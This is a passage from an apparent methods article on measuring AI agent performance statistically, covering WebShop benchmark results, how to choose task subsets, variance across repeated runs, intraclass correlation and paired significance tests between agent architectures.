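| PlanAct | 0.2979 | 0.2809 | 0.3692 | 0.3766 | 0.4667 | 0.4930 |
| PlanReAct | 0.3770 | 0.3966 | 0.3125 | 0.4032 | 0.5483 | 0.5436 |
| BOLAA | 0.5040 | 0.4986 | 0.5612 | 0.5618 | 0.6567 | 0.6354 |

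BOLAA ranks first for all three models in both tables, but some lower ranks change. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, zero-shot with thinking rises from fifth to third, and plain zero-shot falls from fourth to last. With Vicuna-33b, PlanAct and PlanReAct swap second and third place. Of the 45 pairs of architectures (15 per model), 40 keep the same order. In each of the five pairs that flip, the two scores were within 0.06 of each other on the 900 tasks.

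The average shift, ignoring its direction, is 0.017. One is far larger than the rest: Vicuna-33b's score with PlanReAct rises from 0.3125 to 0.4032. At an average of 0.3125, the standard deviation can be at most 0.4635. If the only difference between the experiments was a random choice of 200 tasks from the 900, the shift is at least

$$\frac{0.0907}{0.88 \times 0.4635/\sqrt{200}} \approx 3.1$$

standard errors. Alternatively, suppose that all the variance was luck in each attempt. The two averages are then independent, each with its own error, and the shift is at least

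$$\frac{0.0907}{0.4635\sqrt{1/200 + 1/900}} \approx 2.5$$

standard errors.

Both figures are less striking than they look because this is the largest of eighteen shifts. If the shifts were independent and due only to chance, at least one would reach 3.1 standard errors about 3% of the time, and 2.5 about 20% of the time. But the 20% assumes that luck accounts for all the variance, which would require every task to be equally hard for the agent. Tasks differ in difficulty, so the true probability is probably lower. This 9-point shift is also larger than the run-to-run variation reported in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), where the same coding agent's success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points over ten runs of 500 tasks.

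An unusually easy subset is also a poor explanation, because it should have raised Vicuna-33b's scores with other architectures too. The model's other five scores rose by less than 0.02, and its BOLAA score barely changed. The subset would have to suit almost only this combination of model and architecture.

The results may therefore differ for reasons other than chance. The PlanReAct prompt, the code that reads Vicuna's replies or the version of Vicuna may have changed between August 2023 and February 2024, or the 200 tasks may have been chosen deliberately. Comparing the two experiments on each of the 200 shared instructions would help separate these explanations.

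### Random, stratified, greedy and mid-difficulty subsets

The simplest way to pick a subset is to draw it at random. A random draw favours no architecture in advance, and the standard error formulas apply to it, but it occasionally produces an unrepresentative subset. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, compared scores on random subsets with scores on the full benchmark. Most were close, but a few were far off. On ten agent benchmarks, the score on a random 20% of the tasks differed from the full score by an average of 3.65 percentage points, compared with 2.11 points on 44 text benchmarks.

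The bad draws occur because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. If a subset contains too many hard tasks, nearly every model's score drops. Ling and colleagues show that testing more models doesn't average this error away, since they share it.

BestRand draws many random subsets from a larger pool of tasks and keeps the most typical one. A few cheap models first attempt the whole pool. A program then picks the subset on which these models' average scores are closest to their averages on the whole pool. On the agent benchmarks, this cut the average error from 3.65 points to 3.14 when 20% of the tasks were kept.

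Stratified selection divides the tasks into groups, such as complexity levels, and draws a set number from each. This prevents a subset from containing mostly easy or mostly hard tasks by accident. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with an average reward of 0.8, and half are hard, with an average of 0.4. The difference between the groups contributes 0.04 to the variance in reward. If the total variance is 0.16, drawing 100 tasks from each group removes that 0.04 and lowers the standard error on 200 tasks from 0.028 to 0.024. Stratification doesn't lower the standard error if the groups have the same average reward.

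Greedy selection uses the results of earlier agents. Starting from an empty subset, a program adds whichever task most improves its prediction of those agents' full scores, and repeats this until the subset is large enough. With hundreds of tasks and only a couple of dozen earlier agents, results on some tasks will match the full scores by luck, and the program will pick those tasks. The subset may then predict a new agent's score badly, even if it predicts the earlier agents' scores well.

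Mid-difficulty selection also needs earlier results, but its rule is simple. It keeps the tasks that some agents solve and others don't. If 11 of 22 agents solve a task, it separates 121 of the 231 pairs of agents. If only 2 solve it, it separates 40 pairs, and if none solve it, it separates none.

### Ndzomga's comparison of selection methods

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tested these approaches on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and seven benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, including Online-Mind2Web. The data cover 33 architectures and more than 70 model configurations. The mid-difficulty rule kept every task with a pass rate between 30% and 70% among earlier agents, and each competing method got the same number of tasks.

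In each test, Ndzomga chose tasks using the results of some agents and checked how well those tasks worked for the agents held back. Depending on the test, these were a single agent, a random fifth of the agents, all the agents built on one architecture, or agents that joined the leaderboard later. Holding agents back matters because a subset has to work for agents that nobody has tested yet.

One measure of success was the rank correlation between the agents' order on the subset and their order on the full benchmark, which is 1 if the orders match and about 0 if they are unrelated. The other was *R*², the share of the variation in scores on the full benchmark that the subset could predict. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as accurate as giving every agent the average score, and negative for worse ones.

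The subsets predicted rankings much more accurately than scores. With the best method for each benchmark, the average rank correlation stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 in every kind of test. *R*² was 0.90 when one agent was missing, but fell to 0.65 for unfamiliar architectures and 0.54 for a random fifth of the agents. On Online-Mind2Web with unfamiliar architectures, it was below zero even though the rank correlation remained above 0.90. The shared errors that Ling and colleagues describe probably explain part of this, since a subset that is too hard can lower every score without changing the order.

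These are the rank correlations for each method on Online-Mind2Web, where the subsets had about 86 of the 300 tasks, and the averages over all the tests:

| Method | Online-Mind2Web | All tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-difficulty (30% to 70%) | 0.921 | 0.910 |
| Easiest tasks | 0.913 | 0.894 |
| Stratified by difficulty | 0.798 | 0.875 |
| Greedy | 0.612 | 0.842 |
| Random, average | 0.808 | 0.816 |
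| Random, worst subset | 0.543 | |
| Random, best subset | 0.962 | |

The best random subset beat the mid-difficulty rule, but a team that draws only one can't tell whether it has the subset at 0.962 or the one at 0.543. Drawing at random is especially risky on Online-Mind2Web, where the average correlation between agents' results on one task and on another was only 0.03, the lowest of the eight benchmarks, so results on a few tasks are a poor guide to results on the rest. On Terminal-Bench, random subsets matched the mid-difficulty rule on average, with both at 0.980.

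Choosing the easiest tasks worked nearly as well as choosing the middle ones, while choosing the hardest was much worse, with an average correlation of 0.638. On benchmarks where most tasks are hard, the easiest tasks are largely the mid-difficulty ones, and the easiest and middle sets were the same or nearly the same on four of the eight benchmarks. Most of the benefit seems to come from dropping tasks that hardly any agent can do.

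The rule cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% on each benchmark except SciCode, a science coding benchmark with only four tasks in the 30% to 70% range. For Online-Mind2Web, it kept 95 of the 300 tasks and saved a median of $189 per agent.

Choosing the subset requires first running five to ten agents on the full benchmark, and about fifteen for stable results. The subset also becomes less useful as agents improve, because tasks that once separated them become easy for all of them. Ndzomga recommends running the full benchmark occasionally, choosing new tasks if the rank correlation falls below 0.75, and reporting only rankings from the subset. A raw average on mid-difficulty tasks doesn't estimate the full benchmark average, because the selection excludes the easiest and hardest tasks.

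The rule can also hide a new architecture's main advantage if that advantage is solving tasks that every earlier agent failed, because the rule removes those tasks. Researchers who expect such a gain should include hard tasks and say how they chose them.

### Close pairs and partial credit

A high rank correlation for a whole leaderboard is weak evidence about two agents with similar scores. Suppose a subset ranks 22 agents but swaps first place with second, third with fourth, and so on down the list. All eleven of these neighbouring pairs are in the wrong order, yet the Spearman rank correlation is 0.988 and 220 of the 231 possible pairs (95%) are in the right order.

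When agents' scores vary widely, most pairs are easy to rank. Almost any subset can separate an agent that completes 10% of the tasks from one that completes 40%. Ndzomga's best methods ordered about 90% of pairs correctly when the tests involved unfamiliar architectures, and the WebShop tables agree on 40 of their 45 pairs, or 89%. This is accurate enough to show roughly where an agent stands, but a claimed gain of two or three points involves a close pair, where mistakes are most likely.

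The findings may also not carry over to WebShop's average reward. All eight benchmarks have pass-or-fail outcomes, or nearly so, and Ndzomga warns that other kinds of grading may behave differently. One of the eight, a customer-service benchmark, gives a reward for each task, and the study counted any reward above zero as a pass. On WebShop, that rule would pass the agent that bought a 100-pack of strawberry banana crisps and received a reward of 0.125.

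Counting only perfect purchases as passes causes a different problem, because it can exclude tasks that separate better agents from worse ones. If half the agents earn 0.25 on a task and the other half earn 0.75, the pass rate is zero and the rule drops the task. Using the average reward instead of the pass rate doesn't solve this. If all the agents buy the same nearly correct product for a reward of 0.5, the average falls in the middle range, but the task doesn't distinguish between the agents.

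For graded rewards, a more sensible rule might be to keep the tasks on which earlier agents' rewards vary most. But the rule would need testing first, and it could favour different tasks depending on whether agents are ranked by average reward or by success rate. Until then, a random or stratified subset is the safer choice for WebShop.

### Tuning an agent on the subset that will judge it

Even a well-chosen subset gives misleading results if researchers use it to design the agent. They might run a new architecture on 200 tasks, read the failures, rewrite the prompt and run it again, then report the best score after ten rounds. Some of the changes may be real improvements, but others will have helped only on those tasks or in that run.

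Messing gives a formula for how much picking the highest-scoring version inflates a score when all the versions are equally good. The expected inflation is the standard deviation of the noise multiplied by the average value of the largest of *K* draws from a standard normal distribution, where *K* is the number of versions. That multiplier is about 1.16 for five versions, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. The noise includes only what differs between versions, since an easy subset raises every version's score. If its standard deviation is 0.02, the highest-scoring of ten equally good prompts will score about 0.03 too high on average, which is more than xLAM's lead of 0.020 over GPT-4 with the plain zero-shot architecture.

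Messing also describes a case outside web navigation in which a developer privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a public leaderboard and published only the top scorer. Based on a sample of the leaderboard's human votes, picking the best of 27 equally good variants would add about 45 points to the chosen variant's rating, enough to change the order of models ranked close together.

Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse, and *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes a correction for it. In one check with five candidates fixed in advance and 1,001 law questions, the paper's 95% intervals contained the target value 95.05% of the time. That check didn't repeat the tuning, so it doesn't show how the intervals would perform if researchers kept adding new candidates after seeing each result.

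The simpler protection is to tune the agent on tasks outside the test set. Researchers who plan to test on 200 of the 900 WebShop tasks can use the other 700 to adjust prompts, choose worked examples and fix bugs. They can then freeze the agent and run it on the 200. If they change the agent after seeing the results, those 200 become tuning tasks too, and a fair test needs new ones.

Training data can leak into a test in the same way. Zhang and colleagues say they reserved their 300 HotpotQA questions for testing, but they don't say the same about the 200 WebShop tasks, although xLAM's training data included WebShop records. If any of those records came from the test tasks, some of xLAM's advantage would come from training on the answers.

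## How many times to run each task

Running the same agent twice on the same 200 tasks usually gives slightly different average scores. The size of that difference shows how much of a published gain could be luck.

### Why the same agent gets different results

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and a setting called the temperature controls how often the program picks one other than the most likely. At temperature 0 the program always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should produce the same reply every time.

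Setting the temperature to zero often doesn't make a model's output identical across runs. Computers round the numbers they add, so the total depends slightly on the order of the additions. That order can change with the hardware and with the other requests the server is processing at the same time. If two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from a different text.

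Bjarnason and colleagues measured where repeated runs of coding agents first differ. For DeepSWE-preview, an open model trained for programming, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at its usual temperature and 56 at temperature 0. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to change how part of the web framework Django loops over pages. The first 93 tokens were identical, then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed. The other searched the whole directory and passed. A WebShop agent could fail in the same way if one changed word in its query pushed the right product off the first page of results.

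Websites also make results vary between runs. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti et al., 2026) lists timeouts, pages that fail to load and interfaces that behave inconsistently. For instance, an agent that reads a page before a menu has loaded may decide that the option it needs doesn't exist. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) identifies vague instructions as another source of variation, since an agent can interpret the same request differently on different attempts.

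Earlier attempts can also change a site in ways that affect later ones. If one attempt leaves a deodorant in the basket, the agent may buy two on the next attempt. To prevent this, *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on 23 business applications, restores each application to a saved state before every task.

Results can still vary widely after such a reset. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted one of the benchmark's human-resources tasks three times and earned 0, 0.214 and 0.679 of the available points. On an expense-reimbursement task, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10, while Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 all three times. Scores vary partly because agents have a limited number of steps, so one that spends 50 of them struggling with a form may not have enough left to finish.

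Shi and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how much a typical task varies. They also argue that the reset rules out the environment as a cause. It does rule out leftover state, but pages can still load at different speeds.

### What 60,000 coding attempts show

The largest set of repeated runs comes from coding. In February 2026, Bjarnason and colleagues published results for three models, each with two scaffolds and two temperature settings. They ran each of the twelve configurations ten times on the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. A configuration's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, the range mentioned earlier. The standard deviation of the ten scores was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

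Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce the variation. The standard deviation rose for four of the six pairings of model and scaffold and stayed the same for the other two. Ten runs give a standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value, so this is weak evidence that temperature 0 increases the variation, but it clearly doesn't eliminate it. It can also change what the experiment measures. DeepSWE-preview's success rate with one scaffold fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

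From the standard deviation, they calculate how many runs per agent it takes to detect a gap between two agents:

$$\text{runs per agent} = 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2 \approx 15.7 \left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

σ is the run-to-run standard deviation and Δ is the true gap. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 give a 5% chance of finding a gap when the agents are equally good and an 80% chance of detecting a gap of Δ. If σ is 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gap takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point gap takes 36.

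Going from 500 tasks to 200 multiplies the standard deviation by √(500/200), or 1.58, which raises it from 1.5 points to about 2.4. Two runs of the same agent would then typically differ by about 3.4 points. Detecting a 2-point gap takes about 22 runs per agent instead of nine, but the total number of attempts barely changes, from 4,500 (nine runs of 500 tasks) to 4,400 (22 runs of 200).

This rescaling assumes that luck on one task is independent of luck on another, that the 200 tasks are as unpredictable on average as the 500, and that both agents vary by the same amount. It also applies a figure from coding agents to web agents. Most importantly, the formula treats the list of tasks as fixed, so 22 runs would compare the agents only on those 200 tasks.

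### Repeated runs of web agents

Repeated runs of web agents are rarer, but several appeared in 2026. They are easiest to compare by within-task variance, which is the variance of an agent's score over repeated attempts at one task, averaged over all tasks. If an agent passes a task with probability *p*, that task's variance is *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0 when the agent always passes or always fails, and peaks at 0.25 when it passes half the time. Dividing the within-task variance by the number of tasks and taking the square root gives the run-to-run standard deviation of the agent's average score.

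Two runs of each task are enough to estimate the within-task variance. If an agent passes a task with probability *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*) and two runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so the within-task variance is half the share of tasks that flip between pass and fail. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build websites, ran the same coding model twice at temperature 0. Of 980 tasks, 113 (11.5%) flipped, which gives a within-task variance of 0.058.

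*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li et al., 2026) reports three runs of a GPT-5-mini agent on WebArena. The agent completed 65.4% of the 812 tasks at least once and 43.3% all three times, so 22.1% had mixed results, which gives a within-task variance of 0.074. On the three site categories with 180 to 187 tasks, the best and worst runs differed by 2.8 to 4.4 percentage points.

Hajimiri and colleagues ran three models with four scaffolds on 655 WebArena tasks, three times each. The standard deviations for individual sites range from 0.5 to 4.8 points. Both extremes come from the same scaffold on the same 106 tasks, with different models. A standard deviation from three runs is very unreliable (its 95% confidence interval extends from about half the estimate to six times it), so the individual figures mean little. Pooling the 36 standard deviations from the sites with 180 to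 187 tasks gives a more reliable estimate of 1.9 points.

| Agents | Within-task variance | Run-to-run standard deviation on 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agents, median (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 0.11 | 2.4 points |
| GPT-5-mini on WebArena (Ye and colleagues) | 0.074 | 1.9 points |
| Three models on WebArena, pooled (Hajimiri and colleagues) | 0.069 | 1.9 points |
| Website-building model (*WatchPoint*) | 0.058 | 1.7 points |

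The *WatchPoint* figure is probably too low for a whole run, because tasks that test the same project tend to pass or fail together. With another model, the pass rate on one project fell from 60% to 25% between two runs.

The variation can also be much smaller. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 desktop tasks five times each. It earned full credit every time on 42 tasks, four times out of five on two, and never on the other six. The within-task variance is therefore 0.008, which gives the score on a run of 200 tasks a standard deviation of 0.6 points. As agents get better at a benchmark, fewer tasks have results that vary between runs, so an old figure for run-to-run variance may not apply to a new agent.

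None of these results come from WebShop, where partial credit could make the variance between runs of the same task larger or smaller. If that variance is about 0.08, the average reward over 200 tasks has a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.02, which is as large as xLAM's lead over GPT-4 with the plain zero-shot architecture.

Tasks on live websites may need to be repeated on different days. *PersonaTrail* (2026) reports standard deviations of up to 1.4 points over three runs on live sites and attributes them mainly to changes in the sites, because the models ran at temperature 0. The coding results make that explanation doubtful. Still, if a site is slow for an afternoon, every attempt that afternoon is affected, and adding more tasks to the same run won't average out the effect.

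Agents that learn as they go cause a similar difficulty. Ye and colleagues tested two methods in which the agent writes notes after each task and consults them later. A chance event early in a run can then affect many later tasks, so the results of different tasks are no longer independent. In 17 of 24 comparisons, the agents with notes varied more from run to run than the plain agent. With one of the methods, the gap between the best and worst of three runs on WebArena's code-hosting site grew from 4.4 to 7.8 points.

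Repeating such a run in the same order can also miss a bigger problem, which is that the result may depend on the order. WebArena's default order starts with easier tasks, and in that order this method raised the average success rate by 1.5 points, which could be chance. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, the agent did 4.5 points worse than without notes. Agents with memory therefore need several complete runs in different orders.

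In the Online-Mind2Web paper, Xue and colleagues ran an automatic judge three times on the same agent attempts and report an average standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, with a maximum of 1.8. The judge is a language model that examines screenshots of an attempt and decides whether it succeeded. These figures measure how much a score changes when the judge grades the same attempts again. They aren't estimates of run-to-run variance, because they leave out the variation that running the agents again would add.

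### More tasks or more repeats

A team with a fixed number of attempts can spread them over many tasks or repeat fewer tasks, and the better choice depends on where the variance comes from. The formula from the previous section separates differences between tasks from luck. Milletarì and Kundu point out that this split also applies to results that aren't pass-or-fail, and a short derivation shows why it covers WebShop's partial credit.

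The score on one attempt at a task is *p* + *e*, where *p* is the agent's long-run average on that task and *e* is the attempt's random deviation from that average. The between-task variance, σ<sub>b</sub>², is the variance of *p* across tasks, and the within-task variance, σ<sub>w</sub>², is the variance of *e*.

Now average *T* attempts at the same task. The value of *p* is the same in all of them, so repeating the task does nothing to its variance. The *T* independent pieces of luck partly cancel, and their variance falls to σ<sub>w</sub>²/*T*. The task's average therefore has a variance of σ<sub>b</sub>² + σ<sub>w</sub>²/*T*. Averaging over *n* independently drawn tasks divides all of this by *n*:

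$$\text{variance of the mean} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nT}$$

We assume both variances are 0.08, which would fit an agent that completes 80% of its tasks, with half of the total variance due to luck. The table gives the standard error of the average for four ways of running WebShop. The middle column includes the finite-population correction to the between-task variance.

| Design | Attempts | Shopping tasks in general | The 900-task benchmark | Only the tasks run |
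|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks once | 200 | 0.028 | 0.027 | 0.020 |
| 50 tasks four times | 200 | 0.045 | 0.044 | 0.020 |
| 200 tasks five times | 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.009 |
| 900 tasks once | 900 | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.009 |

For a claim about shopping in general, adding new tasks is more useful than repeating the same ones. Running 50 tasks four times takes as many runs as running 200 tasks once, but gives a standard error 58% larger. Running the 200 tasks five times instead of once lowers the standard error by only 23%, and even unlimited repeats would not bring it below 0.020. Running all 900 tasks once takes 100 fewer runs than running 200 tasks five times and is far more precise.

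The advice changes if the claim is only about a fixed list of tasks, because then only repeated runs can reduce the error. Running a fixed set of 200 tasks five times instead of once cuts the standard error from 0.020 to 0.009. Running 50 tasks four times gives the same standard error as running 200 tasks once, 0.020, but the result applies only to those 50 tasks.

Repeats help less in the WebArena results from Ye and colleagues than in the example. Their agent's average success rate was 54.8%, so the total variance of a single attempt at a random task was about 0.248. Luck accounted for 0.074 of this and differences between tasks for the other 0.174. With 200 such tasks, going from one run per task to five would reduce the standard error from 3.5 points to 3.1 when estimating the success rate on tasks in general, and from 1.9 points to 0.9 when estimating it on those 200 tasks alone.

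To calculate the standard error for a claim about tasks in general, researchers should average each task's scores over its repeats, then divide the standard deviation of the *n* averages by √*n*. This includes both kinds of variance. For a claim about a fixed list of tasks, they should calculate the variance of each task's repeats, average these variances over the tasks, divide by *nT* and take the square root.

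### Intraclass correlation

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose reporting the split between the two variances as a single number, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

The ICC is 1 when every attempt at a task gives the same result, and 0 when all the tasks are equally hard for the agent and the variation is entirely luck. The ICC is 0.5 in the WebShop example above and about 0.70 for the WebArena agent.

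The ICC can help in deciding how many times to run each task. Running each task *T* times, rather than once, multiplies the variance of the mean by ICC + (1 − ICC)/*T*. With five runs, the standard error falls by 34% if the ICC is 0.3, by 23% if it is 0.5 and by 13% if it is 0.7. These percentages apply to claims about tasks in general.

Mustahsan and colleagues measured the ICC on two sets of questions, GAIA and FRAMES, which agents answer by searching and reasoning over several steps. They ran most configurations 64 times on each question. On FRAMES, GPT-5 with web search had an ICC of 0.496, with a between-task variance of 0.088 and a within-task variance of about 0.089, which is close to the WebShop example. On the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-4o with search had an ICC of 0.304, while GPT-5 had 0.629.

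The paper interprets GPT-5's higher ICC as a large improvement in consistency. But the ICC also depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty, which is the main reason it rose here. GPT-4o answered 6.6% of these questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 44.2%. The paper's between-task and ICC figures imply a within-task variance of about 0.044 for GPT-4o and 0.094 for GPT-5. GPT-4o's results varied less because it failed nearly every time. Within-task variance is a more direct measure of an agent's consistency, but it should be read alongside the success rate.

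For the same reason, I don't think their rule for replacing one agent with another works. They say that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC improves too. On FRAMES, GPT-5 scored 77.3% with an ICC of 0.496, while GPT-4o with search scored 63.5% with an ICC of 0.735. With 64 attempts at each of the 50 questions, the luck of individual attempts adds a standard error of only about 0.7 points to the difference. The 14-point gain on those questions is therefore real, although GPT-5 was also less consistent on them, which may matter to a user.

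The paper's ICC estimates are also too high when each task is run only a few times. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, the estimate fell from 0.428 with two attempts per question to 0.341 with eight and 0.304 with 64. The formula uses the variance of the tasks' observed averages as the between-task variance, but that also includes chance variation equal to σ<sub>w</sub>²/*T*. Based on the 64-attempt results, this chance variation alone would produce estimates of about 0.48 with two attempts and 0.35 with eight, so it explains most of the decline. Subtracting it would remove this bias. The paper recommends at least 32 attempts for such questions because the estimate takes that many to stabilize, but a corrected estimate might need fewer.

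A more serious problem is the formula they give for the standard error of an accuracy score μ, the share of correct answers:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{Tn}}$$

This treats *T* attempts at each of *n* tasks as *Tn* separate tasks, the mistake Milletarì and Kundu's simulation illustrates. It also conflicts with the decomposition later in the same paper.

In the WebShop example with 200 tasks run five times each, the formula gives 0.013. The correct value is 0.022 for shopping tasks in general and 0.009 for those 200 tasks alone. The formula works for tasks in general only when each task is run once.

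The paper's tables don't follow the formula. For GPT-4o on the 53 easiest GAIA questions, the formula would give a 95% margin of error of 1.4 points, but the table lists 8.7, which matches the spread of the 53 question averages. The tables are a better guide than the formula for a reader who wants to copy the paper's method.

If the total number of attempts is fixed, adding tasks is better than repeating them until the team runs out of tasks. The variance of the average score has a within-task part, which depends only on the total number of attempts, and a between-task part, which shrinks as the number of tasks grows. For example, if the between-task variance is five times the within-task variance, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each.

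### Spending 1,000 WebShop attempts

Running each task only once can't show how much of the variance is luck. Repeating a small random sample of the tasks is a way to find out with few extra runs. A team that can make 1,000 WebShop attempts could run 900 tasks once and then run a random 100 of them again.

For each repeated task, the team would square the difference between the two rewards. Half the average of these squares estimates the within-task variance, whether or not the rewards include partial credit. If tasks were scored pass or fail and 16 of the 100 had different outcomes in the two runs, the estimate would be 0.08, with a standard error of about 0.018. The team could then give separate standard errors for the 900 tasks and for shopping tasks in general, and decide whether another full run would be worth the money.

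## Testing the difference between two architectures

The WebShop tables don't give the reward for each task, so the gaps in them had to be judged as if the two averages were independent. A team that has those rewards can make a paired comparison, which usually has a smaller standard error. Even this smaller error is larger than many of the gains papers report.

### Overlapping error bars

Treating two architectures as tied whenever their 95% confidence intervals overlap, as many readers do, misses real differences. Suppose two architectures each run once on 200 WebShop tasks, and the rewards of each have a standard deviation of 0.40. Each average reward then has a standard error of 0.028 and a 95% interval of ±0.055, so the intervals overlap unless the averages differ by more than 0.111.

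If the two averages were independent, a gap of 0.078 would be significant at the 5% level. The overlap rule requires a larger gap because it adds the two margins of error, as if both averages were far off in opposite directions, which rarely happens. The threshold is lower still when both architectures attempt the same tasks, falling to 0.055 if their rewards correlate at 0.5.

### The variance of a paired difference

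A paired comparison starts by subtracting one architecture's reward from the other's on each task. The average of these differences equals the difference between the two architectures' average rewards, so pairing changes only the standard error of that difference.

Let *a* and *b* be the amounts by which the two rewards on a task differ from their own averages. The difference between the rewards then differs from its average by *a* − *b*, and (*a* − *b*)² = *a*² + *b*² − 2*ab*. Averaging over tasks gives the variance of the difference:

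$$\sigma_D^2 = \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

Here ρ is the correlation between the two architectures' rewards. If a subset contains many easy tasks, both averages rise and their difference barely changes, which the last term accounts for.

With both standard deviations at 0.40 and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the differences is 0.16 + 0.16 − 0.16 = 0.16, so their standard deviation is 0.40. On 200 tasks, the standard error of the lead is 0.40/√200, or 0.028.

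The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true gap that the experiment would detect 80% of the time. A measured lead has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. If the true gap were that size, the measured lead would fall short about half the time. Raising the true gap by another 0.84 standard errors brings the chance of detection to 80%, so the minimum detectable difference is 2.8 standard errors, or about 0.08. The table shows how this minimum depends on the correlation.

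| Correlation between rewards | Standard error of the lead, 200 tasks | Minimum detectable difference, 200 tasks | Tasks needed to detect a gap of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.112 | 6,300 |
| 0.3 | 0.033 | 0.094 | 4,400 |
| 0.5 | 0.028 | 0.079 | 3,100 |
| 0.7 | 0.022 | 0.061 | 1,900 |

Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models on popular benchmarks. Agents that attempt each task once may fall at the lower end, because luck limits the correlation. The correlation between two runs of the same agent equals its intraclass correlation, which was 0.5 in the WebShop example of the previous section. If two different architectures each have an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the correlation between them can't exceed 0.5.

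Even the full 900-task benchmark could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.037 or more at a correlation of 0.5. A 200-task experiment would detect a true gap of 0.02 about 11% of the time, and would then overestimate it, because the measured lead must be at least 0.055 to count as a detection, nearly three times the true gap.

### Miller's framework

These calculations follow Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which applies standard methods of experimental design to language models. It combines the imagined super-population of questions with the split between task differences and luck, both described earlier. For a comparison of two models, the number of questions needed is

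$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B}{\delta^2}$$

In this formula δ is the gap to detect, and ω² is the variance across questions of the true difference between the models. The other two terms are the luck in each model's attempts (the within-task variance), divided by the number of attempts per question, *K*. (In this formula σ² means only the luck, and not the total variance as above.)

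Repeating each task lowers the standard error of a paired difference more than that of a single average, because pairing has already removed most of the variation in difficulty. Suppose luck accounts for 0.06 of each architecture's variance of 0.16, and the rewards correlate at 0.5. Then ω² is 0.04 and luck contributes 0.12 to the variance of the difference. Running each task five times instead of once would lower the standard error of a single average by 16% and that of the difference by 37%. The minimum detectable difference on 200 tasks would fall from 0.079 to 0.050. The same number of attempts on 1,000 different tasks would lower it further, to 0.035.

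One of the paper's worked examples understates how much pairing reduces the variance of the difference between two models' scores. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5, the paper says the variance falls from 1/6 to 1/9, but its own formula gives 1/12. The paper uses 1/9 to calculate that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions, and advises that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. With 1/12, detecting that gap takes about 727 questions. In another example, with 198 questions, the paper calculates that going from one attempt per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. With the correction, it falls from about 12.9 to 6.8.

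Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. This removes the variance between repeated attempts at the same question but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is unchanged, and repeated attempts can no longer reduce any of it.

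The paper's running example shows why counting wins is misleading. Two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, take three tests. Dreadnought wins two, by 3.1 and 2.7 points, and Galleon wins the third by 2.5. In a paired analysis, Dreadnought's wins have standard errors of 2.1 and 1.7 points, so neither is statistically significant. Galleon's win is significant because its test has 5,000 questions and the standard error is only 0.7 points.

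### Tests for graded rewards

A paired bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in the lead directly from the task-by-task differences.

1. Subtract B's reward from A's on each of the 200 tasks. If each architecture ran a task several times, average its rewards on that task first.
2. Draw 200 of these differences at random with replacement, so that some tasks appear twice and others not at all, and take their average.
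3. Repeat the draw 10,000 times.
4. Sort the averages. The middle 95% of them form the confidence interval for the lead.

The two rewards for a task must stay together. Drawing A's tasks and B's tasks separately would throw away the benefit of pairing.

For an average over a few hundred tasks, bootstrapping should give an interval close to the one from the formula, and Miller considers it unnecessary in such cases. It is more useful for complicated statistics, such as the ratio of two success rates.

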